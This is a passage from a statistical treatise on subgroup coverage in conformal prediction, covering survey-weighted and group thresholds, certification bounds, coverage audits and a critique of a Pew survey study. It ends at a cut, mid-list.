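In conformal prediction, Mondrian calibration sets a separate threshold for each subgroup. The evaluator divides the calibration sample into non-overlapping groups, computes a threshold from each group's scores, and gives each new unit its group's threshold (Randahl, Hjort and Williams, 2026, *pintervals*).

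The rank proof also applies within a subgroup. Suppose a simple random sample contains 100 Portuguese conversations. Given that number, every ordering of their scores and the score of a new Portuguese conversation is equally likely. A threshold set at the 91st smallest of the 100 scores therefore covers the new one with probability 91/101, or just over 90%. The same argument works for any other number of Portuguese conversations and doesn't depend on errors in other languages.

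As with subgroup scores, the evaluator must choose the groups before grading and know which group each ungraded unit belongs to. Separate thresholds also require more labels, because each group needs at least nine for a finite 90% interval.

### Adding the survey weights

Suppose the evaluator makes independent draws, picking unit j with probability pⱼ each time. Let G be a predefined subgroup with N_G units, and let P_G be the sum of pⱼ over those units, which is the chance that any one draw lands in G. Now take the draws that did land in G. Given how many there are, they are still independent, and each one picks unit j of the subgroup with probability

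pⱼ / P_G.

A test unit drawn uniformly from the subgroup is unit j with probability 1/N_G. The likelihood ratio is therefore

(1/N_G) / (pⱼ/P_G) = (P_G/N_G) · (1/pⱼ).

The factor P_G/N_G is the same for every unit in G, so it cancels from the threshold formula and leaves the ordinary survey weight. The weighted quantile lemma then applies to the subgroup alone, with the same threshold formula computed from only the subgroup's calibration units. The subgroup doesn't have to be a sampling stratum, so the company can draw conversations according to the judge's confidence and still calibrate by language.

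Poisson sampling works the same way, because the coin flips for Portuguese conversations are independent of the others and so produce their own Poisson sample. The weights are again 1/π − 1. If the company instead stratifies by confidence, an exact guarantee requires separate thresholds for confident and doubtful Portuguese conversations, which leaves even fewer labels for each. A single weighted threshold for all Portuguese conversations gives only an approximate guarantee.

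In the company's earlier design with 400 independent draws, the sample contains on average 15 confident Portuguese conversations with a weight of 80 each and 40 doubtful ones with a weight of 20 each. Ignoring sampling noise, the unweighted 90% point of these 55 scores is 2.59, while the weighted 90% point is 2.25, which is the correct value. Including the new conversation's weight raises the threshold to 2.52 if that conversation is confident and 2.32 if it is doubtful. In the full sample of 400, the same step added at most 0.05.

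Some surveys give everyone in a subgroup nearly the same inclusion probability. According to Lee and colleagues, the US health survey NHANES samples minority groups at higher rates but gives people in the same demographic group about equal chances of selection. The weights then nearly cancel within each group, so the weighted and ordinary thresholds almost coincide.

### Why the groups can't shrink to individuals

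Ideally, the company would have a 90% guarantee for each conversation given everything it knows about that conversation. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) restates an earlier proof that this is impossible in any useful form. If a method guarantees coverage at every value of continuous features, for every possible distribution of the data, its intervals have infinite expected length at almost every value. The problem is milder on a bounded scale. The calibration sample contains no information about an ungraded conversation's own grade unless the evaluator assumes that similar conversations get similar grades. Without that assumption, an interval that is 90% certain to contain the grade, whatever it is, must contain each of the five possible grades with probability at least 90%, so on average it contains at least 4.5 of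 them.

A natural compromise is to require 90% coverage in every subgroup, however defined, that makes up at least a tenth of the population, but this is almost as hard. One way to achieve it is to raise overall coverage to 99%. The intervals then miss 1% of all units, so even if every miss falls in the same subgroup, that subgroup's miss rate is at most 10%. Barber and colleagues proved that, with continuous features, no method that meets this requirement can produce meaningfully shorter intervals on average.

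The difficulty arises because "however defined" allows a subgroup made up mostly of units that the intervals miss. Limiting the family of subgroups avoids this. Barber and colleagues measure a family's complexity by its VC dimension, the largest number of points that its subgroups can separate in every possible way. When the VC dimension is small relative to the number of calibration units in the smallest relevant subgroup, their method gives intervals nearly as short as intervals of that form can be. When it is more than about twice the size of the whole sample, the impossibility result applies again. A short list of languages and topics has a VC dimension well within the range where the method works.

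### Groups that overlap

Mondrian calibration requires groups that don't overlap, but a conversation can be both in Portuguese and about a refund. Barber and colleagues' method uses the largest threshold among the groups a unit belongs to. If Portuguese conversations need a threshold of 2.25 and refund conversations need 1.8, a Portuguese refund conversation gets 2.25. A wider interval still contains every grade the narrower one did, so each group keeps its guarantee. The same reasoning applies to survey-weighted thresholds. However, the intervals become wider than necessary, especially with many overlapping groups.

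Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, avoid much of this excess by building each unit's threshold as a sum of terms, one for each group the unit belongs to. They choose the terms by quantile regression, which for a 90% target penalizes a score above the threshold nine times as heavily as one equally far below it. The fitted thresholds cover about 90% of the scores in every group. For a new unit, they try each possible outcome, refit the thresholds with that outcome's score included, and keep the outcome if its score falls within the unit's threshold.

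This gives coverage of at least 90% in every group on the list, for any distribution. Coverage exceeds 90% by at most

(number of groups) / ((n + 1) × (the group's share of the population)).

With ten groups, 400 labels and a group that makes up a tenth of the population, this limit is 25 percentage points, so it rules nothing out. A randomized version achieves exactly 90%, but its intervals depend partly on a random number. Leaving the new unit out of the fit is simpler, but in simulations by Gibbs and colleagues, coverage could then fall well below the target even with seemingly large samples.

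Their guarantees assume equal-probability draws. For independent unequal draws, the evaluator can multiply each unit's penalty, including the new unit's, by its survey weight. The earlier argument with the bag of units still works, because the fit depends only on the bag's contents and each unit in the bag is the test unit with probability proportional to its weight. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) extends group guarantees to partial membership and to groups that depend on the outcome as well as the features.

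### Learning the groups from the errors

A predefined list of subgroups can miss the distinction that matters most. In *Stochastic Grouping Conformal Prediction for Effective Subgroup Reliability*, Zhong, Tai and colleagues (2026) use a neural network to search for it. The network learns a few typical distributions of nonconformity scores and assigns each unit a mixture of them, such as 70% of one and 30% of another. This mixture estimates how large the error on that unit is likely to be.

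The method then converts each score to its percentile within the unit's own mixture and sets one conformal threshold on the percentiles. For example, an error of 0.9 points is at the 90th percentile for a conversation where the mixture predicts small errors, but at the 30th where it predicts large ones. If the learned distributions were exactly right, one threshold would cover 90% of every subgroup.

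In practice, the guarantee is only for overall coverage. For a subgroup G, Zhong and colleagues proved that coverage is at least 1 − α − Δ_G, where Δ_G is the largest difference between the subgroup's and the population's cumulative distributions of percentiles. The evaluator doesn't know Δ_G, so the bound helps explain when the method works but can't be used to certify a specific coverage level for the subgroup.

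The experiments used four datasets, with a coverage target of 90% and 20 runs per dataset. The table gives the average distance between subgroup coverage and 90%, in percentage points, followed in brackets by the average number of labels per prediction set.

| Data | One threshold | A threshold for every combination of attributes | Stochastic grouping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated diagnoses | 14.5 (2.3) | 6.0 (3.3) | 4.2 (2.2) |
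| Nursery-school applications | 20.4 (2.2) | 15.5 (2.9) | 11.8 (1.1) |
| Hospital records | 27.1 (1.2) | 19.7 (2.8) | 0.8 (1.1) |
| Breast-tissue images | 15.7 (2.9) | 11.6 (3.9) | 6.2 (2.2) |

Stochastic grouping had overall coverage between 90.1% and 91.9%, and its subgroup gaps were the smallest of the eight methods tested on three datasets. On the hospital records, a method that searches for explicit subgroups had a gap of 0.5 points.

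The baseline results make the comparison hard to trust. Coverage can exceed 90% by at most ten points, so an average gap of 19.7 points means that some subgroups fell far below the target. Calibrating within each subgroup should prevent this when the data splits are random, as they were here. On the nursery data, the single threshold covered only 84.2% of all units, although the rank proof guarantees at least 90% on average. Something other than the choice of groups must have affected these results. Even if the reported results are right, the new method left the nursery subgroups almost 12 points off target on average, so it may help shorten prediction sets but can't replace a guarantee for a named subgroup.

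### How far one calibration sample can stray

Even an exact coverage guarantee for a subgroup holds only on average over calibration samples. With any one sample, the actual coverage can differ from that average, and it can differ more when the subgroup is smaller.

For an equal-probability sample from a large subgroup, realised coverage exactly follows the Beta distribution introduced earlier. With 32 labels and a 90% target, the threshold is the 30th smallest score, so the parameters are 30 and 3. With 355 labels, they are 321 and 35.

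| Labels in the subgroup | Mean realised coverage | Standard deviation | Chance of less than 90% | Chance of less than 85% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.909 | 0.049 | 37% | 12% |
| 147 | 0.905 | 0.024 | 38% | 2% |
| 355 | 0.902 | 0.016 | 44% | 0.2% |

More labels make large shortfalls rare, but the chance that coverage falls below 90% rises toward one half, because the conformal rule is designed for an average of 90% and the small extra margin from the "+1" disappears. Having more subgroups makes a large shortfall in at least one of them more likely. If the company has ten subgroups with 32 labels each, there is a 73% chance that the intervals cover less than 85% of at least one subgroup.

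Duchi, in *Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction*, studies realised coverage for many groups at once, using quantile regression without the new unit. The main term of the proven error is proportional to

√(α · d · log n / (n × the group's share of the population)),

where d is the number of groups. A group with a quarter of the population share therefore has twice the error. No method of this type can improve on that rate by more than logarithmic factors. The formula has an unspecified constant in front, however, so an evaluator can't use it to calculate a bound for a certificate.

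Known population totals can slightly reduce the spread of realised coverage. *Moment-Calibrated Conformal Prediction with Side Information* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the weights of the calibration units to match facts about the population. In the running example, the company knows that 40% of Portuguese conversations are doubtful. Suppose it draws a simple random sample of Portuguese conversations and reweights the sample to match this share. Since a threshold of 2.25 covers all the confident conversations but only 75% of the doubtful ones, the large-sample variance of realised coverage falls by 17%, about as much as it would with 20% more labels. However, the exact rank guarantee no longer holds, because the adjusted weights depend on which units entered the sample. The proven bound on the average coverage error shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n.

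### Certifying the intervals in use

The intervals cover at least 90% of a subgroup exactly when the threshold is at or above the 90th percentile of all the subgroup's scores. That percentile is a population quantity, so the evaluator can certify coverage by using an upper confidence bound for it as the threshold. With a valid 95% bound, 95% of calibration samples lead to intervals that cover at least 90% of the subgroup.

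Under simple random sampling, this bound can be exact. *Tight Distribution-Free Confidence Intervals for Local Quantile Regression* (2023) explains the standard method, which counts how many sampled scores fall below the percentile. The largest of n scores is too low only if all n fall below the 90th percentile, which happens with probability at most 0.9ⁿ. This is 5.2% for 28 labels and 4.7% for 29, so certifying 90% coverage with 95% confidence takes at least 29 labels. The ordinary conformal rule gives a finite interval with nine labels.

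For weighted samples, survey statisticians use a method that Ralph Woodruff published in 1952. The manual page *Quantiles* for SAS, a widely used statistical software package, lists it as the default. *Confidence Intervals for Quantile Estimation from Complex Survey Data*, by Shah and Vaish, breaks the method into three steps. An evaluator who needs an upper bound would apply them as follows.

1. Estimate the share of the subgroup's scores at or below each possible threshold, using the survey weights.
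2. Calculate the standard error of this share near 90%, and add 1.645 standard errors to 90%. The constant 1.645 gives a one-sided 95% bound.
3. Choose the smallest threshold at which the estimated share reaches this higher level.

If n* is the effective sample size, the level in the second step is

0.9 + 1.645 · √(0.9 × 0.1 / n*).

The 200 labels with weights of 2 and 8 had an effective size of 147 by Kish's formula. At that size, the level is 94.1%, so the evaluator uses about the 94th percentile instead of the 90th. At an effective size of 32, the level is 98.7%. Each of 32 equally weighted scores accounts for about 3% of the total weight, so only the largest score reaches that level. Below an effective size of about 24, the calculated level exceeds 100%, and the interval has to cover the whole scale.

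For equal-probability samples, the approximation agrees well with the exact method at these sizes. With 147 labels, both methods choose the 139th smallest score, while the conformal rule chooses the 134th. With 32 labels, both methods choose the largest score.

Kish's formula is a crude guide here too. For the 55 Portuguese labels it gives an n* of 36, which leads to a level of 98.3% and a threshold of 2.87. The company can instead calculate the standard error directly by applying the variance formula for a weighted share to an outcome that is 1 if a score is below the threshold and 0 otherwise. This gives a standard error of 0.033, an effective size of 83 and a threshold of 2.66. The effective size is larger because the heavily weighted labels again have small scores. The certified threshold is still 0.4 points above the true 90th percentile of 2.25.

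Clustering also affects a threshold differently from a mean. Noonan (2026), in *The Exceedance Design Effect*, shows that the effect on a threshold depends on how often two units in a cluster fall on the same side of it, which can differ substantially from what the correlation between their scores suggests. In a set of reading questions grouped by paragraph, the correlation was almost zero (−0.003) for the scores but 0.064 for being above or below the 90th percentile. The effective sample size also changes with the coverage target. When Noonan sampled whole documents containing about 1,000 sentences in total, they were equivalent to 217 independent sentences for estimating the median score, 485 for the 90th percentile and 621 for the 95th.

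### What the approximation costs

The conformal guarantee holds exactly at any sample size if its sampling conditions hold, but it concerns an average over samples. Woodruff's bound applies to the intervals actually issued, but it is approximate, so the stated 95% confidence may really be 92%, or much less in a bad case. It relies on the estimated share following a bell curve and on a good estimate of that share's standard error. As Noonan warns, putting an estimated effective size into a formula for independent samples doesn't automatically give a valid guarantee.

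With 25 equally weighted labels, for example, Woodruff's method gives the largest score as a 95% bound, but the exact confidence is 92.8%. Evidence from surveys is mixed. *A note on Woodruff confidence intervals for quantiles* (Sitter and Wu, 2001) found that the method performs very well for high and low percentiles, even though the intervals for shares on which it is based do not. In simulations from *Empirical Likelihood Inference With Public-Use Survey Data* (2020), normal-approximation intervals for the 10th and 90th percentiles covered the true value too rarely. *Survey Data Integration for Distribution Function Estimation* (2024) warns that estimated percentiles are extremely sensitive to small samples and small inclusion probabilities.

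According to *Impact of Frequentist and Bayesian Methods on Survey Sampling Practice* (2011), Woodruff's method can fail in stratified samples when most strata contribute nothing to the standard error, which is then too small. The Portuguese sample has a similar problem without strata. All 15 confident scores lie below the threshold, so the calculation assigns them almost no uncertainty. But at 95% confidence, 15 such scores are consistent with up to 18% of confident conversations having errors above the threshold, or 217 of the 1,200. A 90% guarantee allows only 200 misses across all Portuguese conversations.

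For independent unequal draws, an exact alternative is to use the largest score as the threshold and allow for the worst case. The intervals cover less than 90% of the Portuguese conversations only if the draws missed all 201 conversations with the largest errors. In the worst case, those are all confident conversations, which are the least likely to be drawn. Each draw within the Portuguese subgroup picks one of them with probability at least 201/(1,200 + 4 × 800), or about 4.6%. The chance that 55 draws all miss them is just under 8%, so the largest score gives about 92% confidence. Reaching 95% takes 65 draws, compared with 29 under simple random sampling. Oversampling doubtful conversations locates the threshold more precisely if the judge's confidence is a good guide to its errors, but a certificate that doesn't rely on the judge's confidence then needs more draws.

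Clustered samples also have an exact bound, given by Noonan, that allows any dependence within clusters as long as the clusters are independent of each other. With reading passages of five questions each, the bound needs more than 150 passages to certify 90% coverage with 95% confidence. An evaluator with fewer can keep one random question from each passage and use the largest score as the threshold. That takes only 29 passages, but the intervals are wide.

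## Auditing the coverage a subgroup actually gets

The guarantees for thresholds depend on how the evaluator drew the calibration sample, and the more practical ones also rely on approximations. An audit avoids most of these conditions by measuring the coverage of the finished intervals. The auditor freezes the intervals, draws a new probability sample from the subgroup, has experts grade it and records whether each grade fell inside its interval. The weighted share of covered units estimates the subgroup's realised coverage, and the auditor can certify its lower confidence bound.

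### Coverage as a weighted proportion

Freezing the intervals means storing one for every unit on the list before anyone grades the audit sample. Each unit's grade is also fixed, so its interval either covers the grade (1) or misses it (0), and the subgroup's realised coverage is the mean of these values. The Horvitz-Thompson estimator gives an unbiased estimate of this mean from any probability sample, just as it does for a model's accuracy.

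This argument doesn't require exchangeable scores, and it holds however the evaluator made the intervals. They could come from a weighted conformal threshold, a neural network that learns its own groups, or a person's guess. If the method uses random numbers, as some conformal methods do to break ties, the evaluator has to store those too, or the intervals aren't frozen.

The evaluator can't use the calibration sample for the audit, because they chose the threshold to cover about 90% of it. The simplest fresh sample comes from the ungraded units, and the certificate then applies to those units.

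Take the subgroup of 1,000 questions again, and suppose that an automatic judge has supplied an interval for the grade of every answer. The auditor draws 100 of the 200 hard questions and 100 of the 800 easy ones. The intervals contain the expert's grade for 85 of the hard questions and 92 of the easy ones. The unweighted share is 177/200, or 88.5%. With weights of 2 and 8, the estimate is

(85 × 2 + 92 × 8)/1,000 = 90.6%.

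The variance formula for stratified samples gives a standard error of 2.1 points, so the one-sided 95% lower bound is 90.6 − 1.645 × 2.1 = 87.1%. The auditor can certify that the intervals cover at least 87% of the subgroup, but not 90%, even though the estimate is 90.6%. The more conservative Korn-Graubard method gives a bound of 86.4%, so the auditor could certify only 86%. The auditor should choose between the two methods before seeing the grades.

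Missing grades can harm the estimate more than the choice of formula. If the experts skip five of the sampled easy answers as too hard to judge, the audit loses 8 units of weight for each one. Counting all five as misses is safe, but it lowers the estimate by 4 points if their intervals would otherwise have counted as covered.

A coverage audit also doesn't measure whether the intervals are useful. A judge that always returns the interval from 1 to 5 on a five-point scale passes any such audit, because that interval always contains the grade. The audit therefore has to report the average interval width alongside the coverage.

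The result applies only to the fixed set of intervals that was audited. Broden, Simson and Kern (2026), in *Conformal Prediction and the Many-Worlds of Fairness*, show how much coverage can change with the modelling choices behind the intervals. They predicted long-term unemployment from German administrative records using 900 combinations of training data, preprocessing and model type, and applied ordinary conformal calibration with a 90% target to each. Median coverage across the 900 was 88.6% for non-German women and 92.7% for non-German men. It was 91.1% for non-Germans as a whole, so checking only the combined group would miss both deviations. Coverage of the non-German subgroups also varied far more across combinations than overall coverage did.

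A developer could therefore try many versions and publish the audit of the one that looks best. The same problem arises if a developer fails an audit, adjusts the intervals and tries again. Each audit with a fresh sample has up to a 5% chance of wrongly certifying a floor, so the chance of at least one wrong certification in five audits can be as high as 23%. Anyone reading a certificate needs to know how many audits came before it.

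### How many labels a certificate needs

Suppose the intervals really cover 90% of a subgroup, and the auditor wants to certify 85% at 95% confidence. The audit should have an 80% chance of success, which statisticians call 80% power. For an equal-probability sample from a large subgroup, the required number of labels is approximately

n = [(1.645 · √(0.85 × 0.15) + 0.842 · √(0.90 × 0.10)) / (0.90 − 0.85)]² ≈ 280.

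The first term in the numerator limits the chance of certifying a subgroup whose coverage is only 85%. The second gives a subgroup with 90% coverage an 80% chance of passing. The denominator is the difference between these two coverage levels, so halving that difference roughly quadruples the number of labels needed.

Unequal weights multiply the number of labels required by the design effect. If half the labels have a weight of 2 and half have a weight of 8, Kish's formula gives a design effect of 1.36, which raises the requirement from 280 labels to about 380. Sampling a large part of a small subgroup lowers the requirement. For the company's 2,000 Portuguese conversations, the finite-population correction reduces it from 280 labels to about 250.

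The table gives approximate requirements for other cases, again with equal probabilities, 95% confidence and 80% power.

| Floor to certify | True coverage | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 90% | 280 |
| 85% | 95% | 60 |
| 90% | 92% | 1,300 |
| 90% | 94% | 300 |
| 90% | 95% | 180 |

The table has no row for certifying 90% when the true coverage is exactly 90%, because no number of labels is enough. A valid 95% lower bound exceeds the true value in at most 5% of samples, so an auditor who certifies 90% only when the bound reaches 90% will do so at most 5% of the time. More labels bring the bound closer to 90% but don't raise this 5% limit.

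Ordinary conformal calibration aims for an average coverage of 90%, and in large samples the realised coverage is very close to that, so a company that wants a 90% certificate has to build wider intervals. If it calibrates for 95% and achieves it, an audit with about 180 labels will probably certify 90%. The company could instead keep the narrower intervals, advertise them as "90% intervals" and certify 85%, which is honest if the certificate shows both numbers.

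### Stopping when the evidence is strong enough

With the bounds above, auditors can't grade in batches and stop as soon as the lower bound passes the floor. Every extra look is another chance for a bad set of intervals to pass by luck, so the probability of a false certificate rises above 5%.

Some methods do permit continuous checking. In *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement*, Shekhar, Xu and colleagues (2023) developed one for estimating how much of a company's recorded money is misstated. The auditor draws transactions one at a time with known, unequal probabilities, which may change after every draw. Only the selection of transactions is random, and the bounds don't need a bell-curve approximation. To audit coverage, the auditor can replace each transaction's misstated share with a 1 for a missed grade and a 0 for a covered one.

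The method works like a series of bets. Suppose the auditor wants to rule out a miss rate of 15% or more, and draws units with equal probability and replacement. The auditor starts with a stake of 1 and multiplies it by 1.06 after every covered unit and by 0.66 after every miss. At a miss rate of exactly 15%, the stake stays the same on average, since 0.85 × 1.06 + 0.15 × 0.66 = 1, and at higher rates it shrinks. In either case, by Ville's inequality, the probability that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 1/20. The auditor can therefore check after each grade and certify 85% coverage as soon as the stake reaches 20.

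If the true miss rate is 10%, this takes about 280 labels on average, close to the fixed sample size. An audit stops sooner if the sample is lucky, and can otherwise continue until it succeeds. Other multipliers would work faster if the true miss rate were 5%, so Shekhar and colleagues adjust the bets as results come in.

When sampling probabilities are unequal, a miss on a rarely drawn unit gets more weight than a miss on a frequently drawn one. The auditor has to bet little enough to survive the most heavily weighted miss possible, so extreme weights slow the audit.

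*RiLACS* (2021) describes the same stopping rule for elections, where the auditor certifies a result once all plausible values support it. *Auditing Fairness by Betting* (2023) uses inverse-probability weights in a sequential test of whether a model treats two groups alike. The selection probabilities can change over time, as long as each depends only on earlier data.

### Several subgroups at once

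A 95% certificate is wrong up to 5% of the time. If an auditor issues one for each of twelve subgroups and the samples are independent, the chance that at least one is wrong can be as high as 46%. The usual remedy is to divide the 5% equally, so that each subgroup gets an error rate of 0.42%. This raises the constant from 1.645 to 2.64, and certifying 85% coverage when true coverage is 90% then takes about 570 equal-probability labels per subgroup, or more than 6,800 in total.

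To support a single claim that all twelve subgroups have at least 85% coverage, an auditor can test each subgroup at the full 5% level. The auditor makes the claim only if every subgroup passes, and a subgroup with coverage below 85% passes at most 5% of the time, so the chance of a false claim is at most 5%. But with 280 labels per subgroup and a true coverage of 90% everywhere, each subgroup has an 80% chance of passing, so the chance that all twelve pass is 0.8¹², or about 7%. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 590 labels per subgroup.

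Dividing the error rate makes the bounds looser than necessary when subgroups overlap, because their estimates tend to be too high or too low together. In *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, Cherian and Candès (2023) resample the audit data many times and record the largest scaled error over all the subgroups each time. The 95th percentile of these largest errors sets the margin for every subgroup, so all the lower bounds hold simultaneously with 95% confidence in large samples. The auditor can report the worst subgroup on the list after seeing the results without invalidating its bound.

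In Cherian and Candès's example, a 90% prediction set depends on a single variable that runs from 0 to 5, and the subgroups are 1,275 overlapping ranges of that variable. The method certified that coverage was at least 80.2% in every range of length 1 and 83.0% in every range of length 2. They found that adjusting the margin to each subgroup's estimated variance could make the bounds less reliable in practice, so they recommend a common variance by default. Their theory assumes independent draws from one distribution, so an auditor with a stratified or clustered sample would need to resample in a way that imitates the sampling design.

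They also offer a weaker audit that flags subgroups that seem to do badly, while limiting the expected share of false flags. They applied it to COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending, and searched 58 subgroups for false positive rates at least five percentage points above average. They limited that share to 10%, reasoning that a false alarm does less harm than a false certificate.

### The Pew study

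Rafe and Das's study of attitudes to AI combines survey weights, group thresholds and a subgroup audit, and reaches a discouraging conclusion about two of them. Their data come from an August 2024 survey of Pew's panel of American adults. According to Pew Research Center's *The American Trends Panel survey methodology* (2024), 5,410 people took part, and the margin of error was 1.6 points. A simple random sample of that size would have a margin of 1.33 points, so the design effect was about 1.44. Rafe and Das kept the 4,591 people who gave a usable answer about the expected impact of AI and divided them into twelve groups by race and education.

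They split these people at random 100 times. Each split used 1,834 people to train the predictors, 1,383 to set the thresholds and 1,374 to test the coverage. The calibration groups ranged from 32 people (Asian and other college graduates) to 355 (white people with no more than a high-school education). The table shows results with a 90% target for XGBoost, which combines many decision trees and was the strongest of the four predictors. The test data are weighted in every row. The gap is the difference between the highest and lowest group coverage in a split, averaged over the 100 splits.

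| Threshold | Overall coverage | Average answers in the set | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One for everyone | 90.5% | 3.24 of 5 | 13.5 points |
| One per group | 90.8% | 3.28 | 14.7 |
| One per group, pulled toward the overall threshold | 90.6% | 3.25 | 13.3 |
| One per group, survey-weighted | 89.8% | 3.22 | 17.7 |

Separate thresholds made the prediction sets slightly larger and widened the gap they were supposed to close. Adding the survey weights to the thresholds widened it further. The two other predictors that used information about the respondents showed the same pattern. Rafe and Das concluded that separate thresholds do not dependably equalize coverage in complex surveys, and that survey weights belong in the evaluation but shouldn't be "injected naively into calibration".

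If this held generally, it would weaken much of the case for weighted group thresholds. But in simulations by Randahl and colleagues, thresholds that accounted for region brought regional coverage much closer to the target than a single threshold did, and weighted thresholds did better in Wieczorek's school simulations when the sampling was uneven. The main problem with the Pew results is the measure Rafe and Das used.

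### A gap that noise can produce

The largest of twelve noisy estimates tends to be too high and the smallest too low, so the gap between them is too large on average, even if each estimate is unbiased. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, tested six common measures of how much a model's performance differs between groups, including this gap. All six overstated the differences, most severely when there were many small groups.

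Rafe and Das didn't report how large a gap to expect from noise alone, but their group sizes allow a calculation. Suppose every group has a true coverage of 90% and the errors in the measured coverages are independent and normally distributed. The smallest test groups have about 32 people, so their measured coverage has a standard error of 5.3 points. For the largest group, it is 1.6 points. The expected difference between the highest and lowest of the twelve measured coverages is then 12 points.

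Survey weights add noise, with a design effect of 1.44 for the whole survey. The weights probably vary less within a group, so the calculation in the table below uses design effects from 1.2 to 1.44. Rafe and Das also measured the gap with four groups defined by race alone and three defined by education alone, so we can check whether noise explains how the gap changes with the number of groups.

| Groups | Expected from noise, unweighted | Expected from noise, weighted | Measured, weighted |
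|---|---|---|---|
| 12 (race and education) | 12.2 points | 13.4–14.6 | 13.5 |
| 4 (race) | 4.0 | 4.4–4.8 | 5.0 |
| 3 (education) | 2.4 | 2.7–2.9 | 2.7 |

The measured gaps under a single threshold are almost exactly what noise would produce among twelve, four or three perfectly covered groups. The calculation is rough and probably overstates the noise a little, because Rafe and Das balanced the answers within each group when they split the data. Some real differences could therefore be present, but the 13.5-point gap is not evidence of them.

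Noise can also explain why the gap grew from 11.5 to 13.5 points when Rafe and Das switched from unweighted to weighted evaluation. Differences in weight between members of the same group make the group's coverage estimate noisier, and with the design effects above, the extra noise would widen the gap by 1 to 2.5 points. Rafe and Das took the increase as a sign that unweighted analysis understates disparities, since the weights give more influence to underrepresented groups. But coverage is averaged within each group, so only weight differences between its members can change the estimate, and multiplying all of the group's weights by the same number has no effect.

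Averaging each group's coverage over the 100 splits before comparing groups removes most of the noise from splitting. By this measure, separate thresholds narrowed the range across groups from 5.6 points to 3.8. Black college graduates had the lowest average with one threshold, 86.7%, and rose to 92.5% with separate thresholds, where group averages ran from 89.7% to 93.5%. The guarantee for group thresholds concerns an average over calibration samples, so these averages are much closer to the guaranteed quantity than the gap within a single split is.

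Even the 5.6-point range is weak evidence that the groups differ in the population. Averaging over splits doesn't remove the effect of chance on who was surveyed, and the smallest group has only 105 members. If each person's result were the same in every split, chance alone would produce a range of about 7 points. The range expected from chance is actually lower, because a person's result can vary between splits. Black college graduates, with 151 people, fall 3.3 points short of the target, which is little more than one standard error and unremarkable for the lowest of twelve groups.

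Lum and colleagues suggest replacing the gap with the variance between groups and subtracting the part that noise explains:

corrected variance = variance of the measured values − average squared standard error.

The bootstrap, the usual way to attach a margin of error to this measure, adds noise that requires a second correction. Lum and colleagues simulated 100 equally sized groups with identical true accuracy. None of the 95% bootstrap intervals contained the true variance of zero without the second correction, and 99.7% did with it. On census income data, the uncorrected measure suggested clear differences in a classifier's true positive rate by race and age, but the corrected measure was compatible with no difference.

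Counting groups that fall below the target has a similar weakness. *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) audited forecasts of Alzheimer's disease markers for high-risk subgroups chosen before measuring coverage. It found standard intervals more than one point below target coverage in 57 of 68 combinations of subgroup, model and forecast target. Several subgroups had only 40 to 56 test visits. With 45 independent visits and a true coverage of 90%, a subgroup's measured coverage has a 47% chance of being more than one point below the target.

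Their averages with confidence intervals are much more convincing. Subgroups defined by clinical risk fell short by an average of 6.1 points (95% interval 3.3 to 8.9), while demographic subgroups had an average shortfall of zero. Unlike the Pew data, these show a real difference between groups.

### What separate thresholds cost

Coverage measured on a test sample contains noise from both the test data and the calibration data, as Zhong and colleagues explain in the appendix to their paper on stochastic grouping. Test noise makes groups look different when they aren't. Calibration noise creates actual differences in coverage, because each group's threshold comes out somewhat too high or too low and the error affects every later interval.

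With one threshold set by 1,383 people, calibration noise is small and affects all the groups in the same direction. With twelve separate thresholds, the noise is large for the small groups. The highest and lowest realised coverages among twelve groups of these sizes would differ by about 11 points, even if the method worked exactly as proved. Test noise would bring the measured gap to about 17 points in plain random splits without weights. Rafe and Das's gap of 14.7 points is therefore not evidence that group thresholds failed to deliver their guarantee.

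Their practical advice still has merit, because an evaluator has only one calibration sample and will use the thresholds it produces. If the groups have similar errors, as the Pew groups may, separate thresholds replace small lasting differences in coverage with larger random ones. If the groups differ a lot, the case for separate thresholds is stronger. A single threshold covered only 80% of the company's Portuguese conversations, and more data would not fix that shortfall. A separate threshold from a simple random sample of 100 Portuguese conversations would have an average coverage of 90%, with a standard deviation of about 3 points.

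The appendix of the Pew study reports an upper limit as a floor, which makes small groups look safer than they are. It gives the "effective coverage floor" as 93.0% for a group with 32 calibration labels and 90.3% for one with 355, so a reader who trusted it would conclude that the smaller group had stronger protection. These figures come from the formula 1 − α + 1/(n + 1), which is an upper limit on expected coverage. The guaranteed minimum is 90% in both groups, and by the rank proof, expected coverage is 90.9% for the smaller group and 90.2% for the larger.

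### Did the weights do harm?

The worst result in the Pew study, the 17.7-point gap, came from weighted group thresholds. Whether this counts against the method depends on how Rafe and Das calculated those thresholds. A valid weighted threshold has to include the weight of the person whose answer is being predicted, as Lee and colleagues do for health surveys. Rafe and Das write out the corresponding step for their unweighted thresholds but give no formula for the weighted ones, so it is unclear whether they included that weight.

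The results are consistent with a missing step, since leaving it out lowers the threshold, mostly in small groups. With 32 equally weighted labels, for example, the threshold would be the 29th smallest score instead of the 30th, and expected coverage would fall from 90.9% to 87.9%. In the study, weighting the group thresholds reduced overall coverage from 90.8% to 89.8% and made the prediction sets smaller. But weighting could also have lowered the thresholds for other reasons, so these figures don't establish whether the step was missing.

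The gap would probably have widened somewhat even with a correct formula. Unequal weights reduce the effective number of labels in each group, which makes thresholds noisier, and groups of 32 to 80 people already had few labels.

The prediction errors also had little overall relation to the weights, since the single unweighted threshold covered 90.3% of the test respondents when they were counted equally and 90.5% when they were weighted. Weighting the thresholds could therefore help only slightly, while adding noise. In an AI evaluation that deliberately oversamples doubtful answers, the weights are closely related to the errors, and leaving them out can move coverage far from the target. Rafe and Das also did not try a single weighted threshold, which would have used all 1,383 calibration labels.

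The conclusion that weights belong in the evaluation holds up, because coverage is defined over the population. The evidence against using weights in calibration is much narrower. It shows that weighted thresholds can perform badly in small groups where the weights had little to fix, and those thresholds may have lacked a necessary correction.

### What an audit report should state

The Pew study would have been easier to interpret if it had reported a standard error for each group's coverage. Survey organizations already publish this kind of information. Pew Research Center's methodology for two other waves of its panel lists each group's unweighted number of respondents and a margin of error that accounts for the weights. A coverage audit should report at least the following.

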